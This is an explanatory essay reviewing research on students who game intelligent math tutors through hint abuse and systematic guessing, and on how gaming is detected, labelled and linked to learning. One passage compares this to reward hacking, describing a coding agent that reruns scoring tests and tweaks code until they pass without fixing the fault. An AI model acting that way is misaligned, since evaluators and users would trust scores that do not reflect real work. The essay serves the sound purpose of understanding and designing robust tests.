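# Students who game intelligent tutors, and what they teach about exploitable test environments

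## How students game a tutor, and how gaming differs from cheating

In research on educational software, gaming the system means trying to succeed by exploiting the software's properties instead of learning the material and using it. Most of the research concerns schoolchildren who practise mathematics with an intelligent tutoring system, a program that sets exercises, marks each answer at once and gives help on request. Some students discover that they can reach a correct answer by clicking through the help or by trying different answers until the program accepts one. In *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) reported that 10 to 40% of students gamed at least some of the time across the systems researchers had studied by then.

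Teachers rely on a tutor's marks as evidence that a student can do the mathematics, and gaming weakens that evidence. Anyone who builds an interactive test has the same worry, including those who build automatically scored tests for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions. Classrooms are a good place to start studying gaming because researchers could observe it directly.

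### One problem in a Cognitive Tutor

Much of the early work used Cognitive Tutors, mathematics programs that originated at Carnegie Mellon University. By 2007 about half a million American students a year were using them, according to Baker's *Modeling and Understanding Students’ Off-Task Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. A class typically spent one or two sessions a week on the tutor and the rest on ordinary lessons.

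*A formative evaluation of a tutor for scatterplot generation*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes a 2003 lesson that teaches middle-school students to draw scatterplots, graphs in which each dot pairs a value of one quantity with a value of another. For example, a student might see a table of peanut butter brands with columns for name, quality rating, price and jar size, and have to draw a graph that shows whether more expensive brands rate higher. The tutor grades each action separately, as one step. First the student types a variable name beside each axis. Price and rating are correct. Jar size is a quantity but is irrelevant to this question, and brand name is not a quantity. The student then sets the bounds of each axis and the interval between labels, and finally clicks each point into place. The lesson's actual problems had at least eight points each, so plotting took 48%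 of the students' time, even though they found choosing the variables and the scale harder to master.

A wrong entry turns red at once. If the error fits a misconception the designers anticipated, such as putting brand names on an axis, a message explains the mistake but leaves the student to find the right entry.

A student who is stuck can keep clicking for hints. The first is conceptual, and each one after it is more specific, until the last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step. For a scatterplot's horizontal axis, the first hint might be a reminder that a scatterplot needs two quantities, a later one a list of the numeric columns, and the last an instruction to type "price". Baker, Corbett and colleagues recount in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* that designers chose this sequence partly because students had overused an earlier feature that gave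 the answer on demand.

Meanwhile the program uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to estimate the probability that the student knows each skill, and updates the estimate after each answer. Each skill, such as choosing variables or plotting points, has its own estimate, and the student can see them all on screen as "skill meters". The program then selects problems that exercise the skills the student still lacks. Under mastery learning, a student moves on to the next lesson only after showing knowledge of the skills in the current one, which the program measures by correct answers on the first try.

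### Two shortcuts through the same problem

Hint abuse is asking for hints quickly and repeatedly until the last one, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. In the earlier example of the horizontal axis label, a student who does not know the label and does not want to work it out clicks through the hints too fast to read them. She stops at the bottom-out hint and types "price", which the tutor accepts. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, an entry in a learning-science reference work, students typically study the last hint for a while before they copy it.

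According to the same entry, Aleven and colleagues found in 2006 that students in a geometry unit abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid clicks counts as one action. LearnLab also uses "help abuse" more broadly, for any request for a hint the student does not really need, so neither figure measures only clicking through to the answer.

Another student never uses the hint button. For the axis label, he types each column name in turn, which takes at most four tries when there are four columns. For the scale, he types 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until an entry stays black instead of turning red. On a multiple-choice step, he clicks every checkbox. This is systematic guessing, which means entering answers rapidly in some order until the tutor accepts one. The red marking is meant to help students notice an error and think again, but he uses it to check his guesses instantly,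 with complete accuracy and without penalty.

Both students took features designed to help people learn and used them just to finish the problem, but neither broke into anything. Designers probably can't remove this opportunity entirely without also removing the help, since a tutor that never confirms or explains an answer can't teach much.

A patient guesser can advance without learning, even in a tutor that uses mastery learning. His first tries are mostly wrong, so his skill estimates stay low and the program keeps assigning him more of the same. But Baker and colleagues point out two ways he can still move on. The tutor eventually runs out of new problems and assigns old ones again, and a student who remembers the answers could then enter them correctly on the first try. Teachers also reported moving slow students on to the next lesson so that they would not fall too far behind the class.

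The shortcuts do not depend on the skill estimate either. ASSISTments, another mathematics tutor, poses a whole problem and breaks it into steps only when the student has difficulty. The version that Baker, Walonoski and colleagues studied took problems from fixed sets instead of choosing them by estimated skill, yet its users gamed in the same two ways. Both systems mark answers instantly and give hints that end in the answer. The same paper mentions other loopholes in other software: some students restart problems in a tutor that saves only at the end of each one, some choose to work on material they have already memorised, and some post irrelevant messages to an online course discussion.

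### The name and what it covers

Students gamed tutors long before researchers called it gaming. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on eight years of the research, Baker traces the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson in 1973, whose students received computer-aided instruction by teletype. Reports appeared again in the 1990s, and researchers named the particular behaviour they saw. Miller, Lehman and Koedinger used "standard game interaction" in 1999, and Aleven and Koedinger used "hint abuse" in 2000. Some researchers and teachers called the whole phenomenon "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student, but it sounded too pejorative for most publications.

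In 2003, Baker held a contest to find a better name for the behavior. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won with "gaming the system", and two papers introduced the term in 2004. Baker believes the name influenced the field because it let researchers treat clicking through hints and guessing in order as forms of one behavior, look for it in other kinds of software, and connect it with work on schools that game accountability rules and hospitals that game targets. He also notes that Aleven and Koedinger had already linked the abuse of help to poorer learning in 2000.

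In 2004 Baker and colleagues defined gaming as exploiting a tutor's feedback and help to get correct answers and advance through its curriculum. In 2005 Baker adopted a broader definition, which later papers repeat. It covers any attempt to succeed in an educational environment "by exploiting properties of the system" instead of learning the material and trying to answer from that knowledge.

Under either wording, a student is gaming only if she is trying to succeed in the environment and does so by using some property of the software instead of knowledge of the subject. Someone who reads a hint, tries, fails and asks for the next one meets only the first condition, even if she ends at the bottom-out hint. The distinction matters because earlier studies had found that many students with little prior knowledge use help productively. It is also hard to apply, because a student's aim is not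 visible on a screen and has to be inferred from speed and regularity. The working descriptions of both behaviours therefore include words like "quickly" and "systematically", which the general definition does not.

### Why gaming is not off-task behaviour

The title of the 2004 classroom paper classifies gaming as "off-task behavior", the same category as chatting with a neighbour or surfing the web. The paper counts students as off-task whenever learning from the material is not their primary goal, but concedes in a footnote that gaming is on-task if "on-task" means looking at the screen.

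Baker dropped the classification after that single paper and says in his retrospective that he has regretted the title ever since. He does not say why, but his later work suggests a reason. In the 2007 paper, he defines off-task behaviour as disengaging completely from the learning environment and the task to do something unrelated. A student who clicks through six hints in ten seconds is engaged with the software and wants what it rewards. So the observers in the studies behind that paper recorded gaming as a separate category.

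In the 2004 classrooms, the students who gamed most were off-task in other ways about as often as those who never gamed, and only gaming was associated with significantly lower scores on a later test. Gaming and off-task behaviour also tend to look different in a log. The simplest rule Baker fitted for off-task behaviour flagged any action that took longer than 80 seconds, whereas researchers detect guessing and unread hints by looking for actions that are too short.

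A designer who treats gaming and off-task behaviour as the same thing risks replacing one with the other. A bored student who is prompted to return to work can comply by gaming, which the 2007 paper identifies as a problem for any software that responds to off-task behaviour. The old classification has nonetheless persisted. *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Walonoski, 2005) introduced gaming as a kind of off-task behaviour, and Baker was still finding that classification in citations when he wrote the retrospective.

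### Loopholes and rules

Gaming resembles cheating, and teachers may well feel the same about both. According to Baker and colleagues, gaming generally takes advantage of a loophole in a system, while cheating directly violates the system's rules. Pressing the tutor's hint button as often as the program allows breaks no rule, unlike copying answers from a stolen key.

The paper illustrates the difference with the SAT, the standardised test that many American colleges use in admissions. Test-preparation companies teach students how the questions are built, so that they can guess better when they don't know an answer. People generally accept this, and some think it desirable, but hardly anyone accepts cheating on the SAT. The example also shows that gaming is not wrong in every setting. SAT candidates are there to get a score, so they do nothing improper by using these techniques to raise it.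 Students use a tutor to learn, which is why the paper calls gaming "an inappropriate use of a learning opportunity" without calling it dishonest.

The line between gaming and cheating can move when a teacher tells a student to stop guessing, because further guessing then breaks an instruction, even though the keystrokes are the same. Teachers do say this, but Baker reports that the student typically resumes as soon as the teacher walks away. A colleague of his saw the opposite in her laboratory, where students who started gaming stopped when she told them to. Baker sees this contrast as a reason to study gaming in real classrooms. It also suggests that students tend to follow a rule against gaming only while someone is there to enforce it.

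The distinction between gaming and cheating matters less for interpreting a score than for deciding on a punishment. A label copied from a bottom-out hint is no better evidence that the student can choose variables than one copied from a stolen answer key. The remedies differ because gaming breaks no rule. A school can respond to cheating by enforcing the rules it already has, but the designer has to address gaming by changing the environment or its scoring, or at least by writing a new rule.

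### From tutors to other interactive tests

A test's intended skill is the ability that its score should reflect, which here is the ability to draw a suitable scatterplot. An unintended route is any way to get a good score without using that skill, such as hint abuse or systematic guessing.

Gaming a tutor closely resembles reward hacking in AI, in which a system obtains a high score or reward without doing the task as intended. If a coding agent asked to repair a program can run the scoring tests as often as it likes, it can adjust its code until they pass without fixing the fault, much as a guessing student types numbers until the tutor accepts one. The comparison assumes only that the environment scores actions automatically and contains an unintended route to a high score, not that the agent has a student's motives.

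Tutors are a useful precedent because researchers could compare students' scores in the software with their results on a separate test that had no hint button or red marking. This comparison was useful even in the 2003 scatterplot study, which did not track gaming. After the first problem that offered a brand-name type of variable, almost no students chose one again in the tutor, and the skill estimate implied that 99% of them would choose correctly on the test afterwards. But 13% made the error on that test, only slightly fewer than the 17% who had made it before the lesson. Baker and colleagues concluded that students had not properly generalised what they learned in the tutor.

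## Testing whether gaming separates the score from the skill

The 2003 scatterplot study could not show whether gaming had inflated its skill estimates, because nobody had recorded which students gamed. To find out, a researcher has to measure each student's skill before the lesson, record how often the student games during it, and measure the skill again afterwards. Both measurements need an external criterion, a separate test of the same skill on which gaming does not work. The researcher can then compare students who gamed with students who knew equally little at the start but did not game.

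Leaving out any of this allows another explanation for the results. Students who game and then do badly on the final test may have known less to begin with. If the final test had a hint button, they could game that too, and the results would look normal.

This design shows whether students who game learn less than comparable classmates, but it doesn't directly show whether their scores in the software are misleading. Testing that would require comparing students with equal scores in the software to see whether those who gamed do worse outside it. Tutor researchers mostly asked about learning, since tutors are meant to teach. Their answer still matters to test designers, because finishing a lesson is a poor sign of skill if students who gamed it end up knowing much less than classmates who started at the same level.

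### The 2004 classroom study

Baker and colleagues followed this design in 2004 with 70 students aged about 12 to 14, from five classrooms at two suburban schools. The students used a newer version of the scatterplot lesson for two class periods. The day before, they watched a narrated slide presentation on the concepts. They took the pre-test after the presentation, so that comparing it with the post-test would measure the effect of the tutor and not the slides.

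Each test gave the student a data set with four variables and asked for a scatterplot relating two of them. The other two were distractors, like jar size and brand name in the peanut butter problem. The researchers wrote two nearly identical exercises. Half the students took one as the pre-test and the other as the post-test, and the rest took them in the reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty between the exercises would not be mistaken for learning. The researchers marked each step separately, so a student who chose a wrong variable could often still earn credit for giving it a sensible scale.

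While the students worked, an observer watched them one at a time in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, and noted what each was doing. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

The tutor worked well on average, with scores rising from 40% on the pre-test to 71% on the post-test. Gaming was rare, making up 3% of what the observers saw, compared with 11% for off-task conversation. They saw only 24% of the students game at all. But students who gamed more often tended to score lower on the post-test (a correlation of −0.38). Gaming predicted post-test scores about as well as the pre-test (0.32) or the end-of-course test (0.36) did.

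Students who knew less beforehand also gamed more, so prior knowledge might explain some of that correlation. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation that remains after removing whatever the pre-test and the end-of-course test can predict. This partial correlation was −0.34, only slightly weaker.

No other off-task behaviour correlated significantly with post-test scores. The correlations were −0.19 for off-task conversation and −0.08 for both inactivity and solitary distractions such as reading a magazine. Baker and colleagues took this as evidence against Carroll's time-on-task hypothesis, under which students learn less when they spend less time on the material. If lost time were the whole problem, a minute of chatting should reduce learning as much as a minute of gaming. The result also shows why it is useful to record gaming separately. All off-task behaviour combined, including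 gaming, had a correlation of −0.33 with post-test scores, and an observer who recorded only that total might well have attributed the lower scores to chatting.

The contrast between gaming and off-task conversation is uncertain, though. With 70 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to −0.16 for gaming and from about −0.41 to +0.05 for off-task conversation. These intervals overlap so much that the two behaviours could have equally strong links with learning. *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning* (Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker, 2009) cites earlier work that linked off-task behaviour with poorer learning as well.

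### What eight short observations can show

Observers watched each student eight times for 20 seconds, less than three minutes in total, over two class periods. A student who gamed 10% of the time would have had about a 43% chance (0.9 to the eighth power) of never being seen gaming. So the 53 students the observers never saw gaming almost certainly include some who did.

The "frequent gamers" are a shaky group too. If the 3% is a share of all observations, the observers saw gaming about 17 times, in 17 different students, so they must have caught almost every one of those students just once. The researchers split the 17 at the median gaming rate, which was 10% of a student's observations, and called the eight above it high-gaming. A student caught once in eight observations would be above the median, but a student caught once in ten would not, so a student's group may have depended partly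 on how many times they were observed.

Errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation because they count some gamers as non-gamers, so the true correlation would be stronger than −0.38. But small studies with significant results tend to overestimate the strength of a correlation.

Baker recalls in his retrospective that the researchers set out to study off-task behaviour, and that adding gaming to the observers' list took very little extra effort. A link found among several comparisons deserves more suspicion than one predicted in advance. However, the link between gaming and post-test scores would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, works out at about 0.001, and the researchers compared only five kinds of behaviour with the post-test.

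### Is gaming only a symptom of knowing little?

The eight frequent gamers averaged 8% on the pre-test, and none scored above 17%. Students who were never seen gaming averaged 49%. Perhaps students game because they are lost, and being lost, rather than the gaming itself, lowers their marks. To check this, Baker and colleagues picked out the 24 students who were never seen gaming and who also scored 17% or lower on the pre-test.

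| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| No observed gaming, pre-test 17% or lower | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| No observed gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The frequent gamers and the 24 low scorers started at the same level but finished 24 points apart. If gaming were only a sign of low initial knowledge, the two groups should have finished at the same level too. Most students who started this low were not observed gaming, so low knowledge can't fully explain why students game.

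But the comparison includes only eight students. Its p-value is 0.10, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from gamers scoring 53 points lower to 5 points higher. The partial correlation of −0.34 is better evidence because it uses every classroom except one, whose teacher had accidentally thrown away the sheet linking students to their code numbers.

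The pre-test is also limited evidence that these students started out equal, because it was a single exercise on which they all scored near the bottom. Two students could both score 8% even if one needed only a single good explanation and the other didn't know what an axis is for.

Matching students on knowledge does not control for differences in attitude or motivation. In the same data, students who talked more with the teacher or classmates about the mathematics also did worse on the post-test, with a partial correlation of −0.25 after the same controls. Few people would conclude that discussing mathematics harms learning. These students also tended to game more (a correlation of 0.37), and Baker and colleagues suggest that they may have been using the teacher as another source of answers, or that teachers came over when they saw gaming. Anyone who treats the −0.34 for gaming as a measure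 of the harm it caused would have to explain why the −0.25 for discussion should not be interpreted the same way.

In a second study, *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, Baker, Roll and colleagues gave 102 students a questionnaire about their attitudes and the same tests before and after a scatterplot lesson. They measured gaming with a detector, a model that infers it from the tutor's logs, so they could use every action instead of a few short observations. The detector distinguished harmful gaming, which is associated with poor learning, from harmless gaming, and only the harmful kind predicted lower post-test scores.

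This counts as a replication, but a weaker one than the paper suggests. The printed partial correlation is −0.33, almost the same as in 2004, but the F statistic beside it (5.61, with 97 degrees of freedom) and the p-value of 0.02 both correspond to a correlation of about −0.23. The researchers had also trained the detector partly on observations from these same classes, and they distinguished harmful from harmless gaming by whether the gaming students had learned. Some of the link may therefore result from how the detector was built.

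The questionnaire gave mixed support to the idea that gaming is a symptom of something else. The researchers expected gamers to care more about performing well than about learning, but found no such connection. Harmful gaming did correlate negatively with liking computers (−0.19) and liking the tutor (−0.20). Students who liked computers improved by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the others. When the researchers controlled for attitude to computers, the link between harmful gaming and the post-test had a p-value of 0.06, which they call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Students' existing attitude to computers could therefore account for part of the poorer learning.

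### How so little gaming could cost so much

Baker and colleagues report that frequent gamers in the 2004 study learned 38% less, after controlling for pre-test scores. That is a large difference, given that even the students who gamed most spent only a small part of the lesson doing it.

One explanation in the 2004 paper is that students game on exactly the steps they find hardest. In the scatterplot lesson, a student who plots every point honestly but games the choice of variables looks busy for much of the time and misses most of what the lesson could have taught her. Another is that gaming is a visible sign of how a student approaches the software in general. She wants to get through the problems, and learns little even when she works properly. Baker and colleagues warned that a designer could then stop the gaming without improving the learning.

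Cocea and colleagues compared two ways in which gaming and off-task behaviour could reduce learning. The harm could be immediate, if the student learns less from the particular step, or aggregate, if the student gets through fewer steps and so practises less overall. They concluded that gaming tends to do immediate harm and off-task behaviour aggregate harm. This is consistent with how students move through the tutor, since a student who stops to chat comes back to the same unanswered step and still has to work it out, whereas a student who games a step moves on without working it out.

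*The Fine-Grained Impact of Gaming (?) on Learning* (Gong, Beck and colleagues, 2010) estimated the immediate loss of learning from gaming. It combined Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with a detector's judgement of whether the student was gaming at the time. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing includes a learning rate, which is the probability that a student who does not yet know a skill learns it from one practice opportunity. The study found that students learned between one-twelfth and one-fiftieth as efficiently while gaming as they did otherwise.

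If the normal learning rate is 0.12, a student who starts without the skill has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.12)ⁿ of having learned it after *n* opportunities, which is 72% after ten. At one-twelfth of that rate, the probability after ten is about 10%, and at one-fiftieth it is about 2%. A learning curve, which plots performance against practice, would be almost flat for a student who gamed every time.

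These estimates come from knowledge tracing, which infers learning from later answers inside the tutor. The 2004 study avoided this weakness by using an external criterion. A student who games a skill once will probably game it again, and his answers will then be poor evidence of what he knows. The model can therefore produce a low estimate of his learning simply because it lacks evidence.

Gong and colleagues also found that students who gamed more learned less from the practice opportunities where they did not game. Copying an answer on one step can't directly reduce what a student learns from a different step. Earlier gaming may have left gaps that made later practice less useful, or these students may learn less from a tutor whether or not they game. Observation alone can't separate these explanations, so researchers need a trial that changes how much students game and then tests their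 skill.

### State tests and college enrolment

Some researchers have compared gaming with outcomes measured outside the tutor. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) cites Pardos and colleagues (2014) for a link between gaming and poorer performance on a state test, and Adjei and colleagues (2021) for a link between gaming and lower college enrolment. Pardos and colleagues used a school year of ASSISTments logs and an end-of-year mathematics exam.

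A state exam is a demanding external measure. It offers no hints and covers far more than one lesson, so the design of a single scatterplot exercise can't explain a link between gaming and exam results. But the broader the outcome, the more other things influence it. A student who finds mathematics hard or dislikes school may be more likely both to game and to do badly on the exam, even if the gaming itself does no harm. Vanacore and colleagues also read the evidence this way, and suggest that gaming may be related to students' "broader educational struggles". College enrolment is an even weaker measure of mathematical skill, because it also depends on money and family circumstances. These links make gaming useful for spotting students who may need help, but they are weak evidence of how much skill a student lost by gaming a particular exercise.

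### A tutor in which the link disappeared

The most serious counter-evidence comes from Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*. They applied an existing rule-based detector of guessing and hint abuse to 129 students who used an algebra tutor. For each student, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved, (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test). This measure had a correlation of −0.02 with detected gaming (p = 0.86). In one of the two versions of the tutor, students with more detected gaming did better on the post-test.

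The reason was the order of the exercises. The detector flagged much more gaming on exercises with drop-down menus, where a few quick tries may be a normal way to work. In the version with the surprising result, these exercises came late, and students had to master the earlier material to reach them. Stronger students reached them sooner and did more of them, so they accumulated more flags, and they also scored higher on the post-test.

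When Huang and colleagues instead compared each student with what was typical for the same exercise format, level of prior knowledge and amount of practice, the correlation became −0.18 (p = 0.04). This correlation is weak, and they found it after trying several versions of the model and checking each against learning gains. But they report that the approach outperformed the original detector across three datasets, which makes it less likely that they had merely fitted the model to the first dataset.

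Huang and colleagues also list four earlier studies that found gaming was associated with lower learning, but point out that people who build detectors have not generally checked for this. They think detector builders should, because the usual definition of gaming already includes avoiding learning. In their view, a measure of gaming that is unrelated to poor learning is not valid.

That rule is sensible for a detector that will interrupt students, since interrupting someone who is learning does harm, but it is a bad way to find out whether gaming reduces learning. If researchers adjust or discard every measure that fails to link gaming to reduced learning, the remaining measures will show the link even if gaming does no harm. To test the link, researchers have to decide which behaviour counts as gaming before they look at the post-test results.

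## Deciding which shortcuts count and labelling them

Deciding in advance which behaviour counts as gaming is difficult because a log records what students did but not why. Suppose two students are choosing the variable for a graph's axis. Each clicks through four hints in six seconds and types "price", the answer given in the last hint. Their logs are identical up to that point. One student then moves on. The other wanted to see the answer before trying to understand it, and spends the next ten seconds working out why the axis needs price rather than jar size.

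### Gaming that does no harm

Baker and colleagues separated harmful gaming from harmless gaming. The harmful kind typically happens on steps the student does not know. In the scatterplot lesson, a student who can already plot points might click through the hints to get past the eighth point of a problem. This does her no harm because she has nothing left to learn there, but she would miss a good deal of learning if she did the same when choosing variables, which she can't yet do.

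A coder watching a student click can't tell these cases apart, because they differ in what the student already knew and what she learns afterwards. Coders can therefore label gaming as they watch, but they can't tell which of it is harmful. Researchers can then use test results to work that out.

Gaming that doesn't harm learning can still distort a score. A tutor that credits only correct first tries will underestimate the student who clicked through the point-plotting hints. So anyone who wants accurate scores has a reason to label this behaviour, even when a teacher could safely ignore it.

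### The last hint as a worked example

There is good evidence that students learn well from a mixture of worked examples, which are problems shown with their solutions, and problems they solve themselves. Most tutors have no button for requesting a worked example, so the quickest way to get one may be to click through to the bottom-out hint. Many rules for detecting help abuse treat doing this as undesirable.

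Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, estimated how long each student spent thinking about bottom-out hints, assuming that learning from a hint takes time. They did not try to guess what students wanted from the hint.

The estimate is awkward because a log contains only the times between actions. Some students think before they type the answer. Others type it first and think afterwards, which makes the pause before their next action longer. Shih and colleagues therefore added two quantities for each student:

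- Thinking before the answer: the median time from a bottom-out hint to the correct answer, minus the time it takes to type.
- Thinking after the answer: the median time before the first action on the next step, minus the same median when the student had done the previous step without a bottom-out hint.

The estimate treats the student's fastest answer, usually about one second, as typing time. It uses medians because a few pauses were very long (the longest was over 25 minutes). For example, a student might typically answer 8 seconds after a bottom-out hint and then take 9 seconds to start the next step, compared with 6 seconds after a step she did without such a hint. Her estimate would be (8 − 1) + (9 − 6) = 10 seconds.

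The data came from an earlier experiment with a geometry tutor, in which about half of the 39 students had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. Among 18 students who did not have to, time spent thinking about bottom-out hints had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gains, compared with 0.23 for total time on the tutor. Among the 19 who did, Shih and colleagues could measure part of the thinking directly, from the time spent on the justification, and the correlation was 0.41. Thinking time was almost unrelated to pre-test scores in both groups, so the result is not simply due to better-prepared students taking longer.

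The groups are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.48 runs from about 0.02 to 0.77. The paper marks the 0.41 as significant at the 0.05 level, but a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Students who think about hints may also be more careful in general, which could explain their learning.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to define gaming as "reaching the bottom-out hint", because what the student does next also matters. A coder can't use the measure to tell whether a student studied one particular hint, since it needs a median over many hints. Shih and colleagues point out that it is therefore useful for deciding which students need help, but not for deciding when to interrupt.

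### Students who have trouble reading the problem

A student may also rush to the hints because she can't follow the text of the exercise. In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming*, Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues (2025) studied 3,361 middle-school students in a Massachusetts district who used MATHia, the current name of the Cognitive Tutor. A detector estimated how often each student gamed. A second model used each student's work in an introductory lesson to estimate their probability of passing the state's English exam, which served as the measure of reading ability.

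Students with lower predicted reading ability gamed more (a correlation of −0.35). In lessons with a substantial amount of text, the detector flagged 19% of short stretches of activity as gaming, compared with 15% in other lessons.

The first result may partly reflect how reading was measured. An earlier version of the reading measure counted errors and hint requests in the introductory lesson, and the newer model also relies on performance there. A student who games that lesson will make many errors and hint requests, so the model could wrongly rate that student as a poor reader. The model does predict English results, including in a second state, so it must capture something about reading, but the −0.35 can't be taken as a clean measure of how much reading difficulty leads to gaming.

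Better evidence comes from an experiment in the 2022–23 school year, in which 8,036 students completed a seventh-grade lesson in either its original wording or a version rewritten for clarity. With the clearer text, the students most likely to have reading difficulties, the bottom quarter on the reading measure, mastered the material at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time. If they had been gaming because they could not read the problems, their gaming should have fallen too, but Khanna and colleagues found no change. Among the other students, gaming fell only slightly, from 8.4% to 7.6%.

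The weaker readers learned more while their detected gaming stayed the same. Khanna and colleagues suggest that some of what the detector flags in these students may be a sensible way of exploring the tutor's help. The experiment didn't test this, and the students could instead have gamed as unproductively as before and learned more from the rest of the lesson. In the Massachusetts data, more gaming still went with lower scores on the state mathematics exam after the researchers controlled for predicted reading ability. The flagged behaviour is therefore a bad sign on average, even if some of it is reasonable.

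### What students say while they game

In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked ten university students to say what they were thinking as they solved chemistry problems in a tutor. A researcher prompted students to keep talking if they went quiet for more than five seconds. Two coders then divided the log into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming. The researchers also sorted what the students said into four categories: processing information, planning, carrying out a step and noticing an error.

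Students talked more while gaming, averaging 105 words in a gaming clip and 74 in the others, which suggests that gaming was not mindless clicking. The difference shrinks to 18% after allowing for some students being more talkative than others. Students also processed information in 46% of gaming clips, compared with 24% of the rest. One of them read out a hint about molecular weight, wondered what it meant and then said he would "just put 3204 here".

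Part of this follows from how the researchers defined their categories. Reading a hint aloud counts as processing information, and clicking through hints can make a clip count as gaming, so the two will tend to occur together even if the student isn't thinking very hard. At an ordinary speaking pace of around 150 words a minute, the 105 words take about 40 seconds, so a typical gaming clip was not a burst of eight rapid clicks. Talking may have slowed the students down, or the coders may have accepted slower behaviour as gaming.

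Zhang and colleagues also report that students planned less and noticed more errors while gaming, both with p-values below 0.001. These results look much too precise. Planning occurred in 21% of gaming clips and 27% of the others, or about 8 of 39 and 21 of 78. A simple comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.45. Their confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.54 to 0.55, is implausibly narrow for 117 clips from ten people. They also report differences in the order of the four activities, but the direction of some of these differences in the text doesn't match the table.

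The evidence still shows that at least some students read and think about the tutor's messages while they game. Dang and Koedinger, in *The Ebb and Flow of Student Engagement*, had earlier found initial signs of partial engagement by looking at when students gamed during a session. Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as "self-regulated non-learning", in which students manage their own work but aim to finish it rather than learn from it. A definition of gaming that requires students to have stopped thinking would exclude many of these cases.

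### What the label should cover

The general definition of gaming depends on the student's aim, but the studies above show that inferring this aim from a few clicks is unreliable. Harm is also a poor basis for the label, because it becomes visible only later.

A designer can avoid both problems by labelling the route the student took. For example, the label might cover any step completed by hint abuse or systematic guessing, with a time limit that defines "quickly" for each. The designer can then use an external criterion to test separately whether students who take that route lack the skill.

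The drawback is that the label will include some students who behaved sensibly. How much that matters depends on what the label is used for. It would be unfair to scold the student who studied the last hint, and interrupting her could keep her from learning something. But her copied answer doesn't show what she could do before she saw the hint. She may well know the material now, and giving her a new problem would test that.

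### Watching a classroom, 20 seconds at a time

In the 2004 classroom study, Baker and colleagues had observers sort student behavior into six categories: working on the tutor, talking about the subject, talking about something else, doing something else alone, being inactive, and gaming the tutor. Behavior counted as gaming only if the student made several rapid, systematic errors or help requests within the 20-second observation.

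The observers watched students in a fixed order and ignored everyone else. Otherwise they would have turned towards whatever looked interesting and overcounted rare, dramatic behaviours. They watched from the corner of the eye while appearing to look at another student, so that nobody would change their behaviour because they were being watched. If a student did two things within the 20 seconds, only the first counted, so a student who chatted for five seconds and then guessed for fifteen would be recorded as chatting.

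Researchers normally check labels like these by having two people code the same events and calculating Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

The 2004 observers never watched the same student at the same moment, because two adults looking at once might have alerted the student. They therefore couldn't calculate how often they agreed on individual observations. Instead, they both observed one practice class and compared their totals afterwards. The proportions they recorded had a correlation of 0.99 for the six categories and 0.79 for individual students.

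This agreement, which Baker and colleagues call exceptionally high and very good, is almost no evidence that the observers agreed about gaming. Most students were working most of the time, and any two observers who notice that will produce similar totals. Across the whole study, solitary work made up 78% of observations and gaming 3%. With those proportions, if a second observer recorded every instance of gaming as inactivity and agreed on everything else, the correlation between the two observers' six totals would still be above 0.99.

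Observation is also a slow way to collect examples of such a rare behaviour. The observers watched for about three hours in total and recorded only about 17 instances of gaming. An observer watching one student may miss another who is gaming. But an observer can see things that a log can't show, such as a teacher standing behind the student and telling her which button to press.

### Reading the log instead

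A text replay is a short stretch of a student's log, called a clip, laid out for a person to read. It typically shows the time of each action, the problem, what the student entered and whether the tutor accepted it. A coder reads the clip and decides whether it contains gaming. Baker and de Carvalho (2008), in *Labeling Student Behavior Faster and More Precisely with Text Replays*, estimated that this method is about 40 times faster than classroom observation. Much of the advantage comes from being able to label old logs at any convenient time instead of visiting schools.

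Two people can also read the same clip without disturbing anyone, so their agreement is easy to calculate. The coders in the think-aloud study reached a kappa of 0.86 for gaming on 100 clips. This is useful evidence that they applied the same standard, but the standard could still be wrong. Both coders could, for example, mistake studying a bottom-out hint for gaming.

Even coders find it hard to say what they look for. Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker (2014) tried to write it down by observing and interviewing an expert who labelled clips from an algebra tutor. They found that the expert first interpreted individual actions, for instance by treating an answer that came after a very short pause as a guess, and then looked for patterns in the sequence of interpreted actions.

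One such pattern, slightly simplified, is two different wrong guesses in a row, then a third quick attempt. The invented log below illustrates it with a student who has to choose the interval between labels on an axis. Here, any answer within five seconds of the previous action counts as a guess.

| Action | Pause before it | Entry | Tutor's marking | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
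| 1 | 12 seconds | 1 | Wrong | Thought first |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 2 | Wrong | Guess |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 3 | Wrong | Guess |
| 4 | 2 seconds | 4 | Wrong | Guess |
| 5 | 2 seconds | 5 | Correct | Guess |

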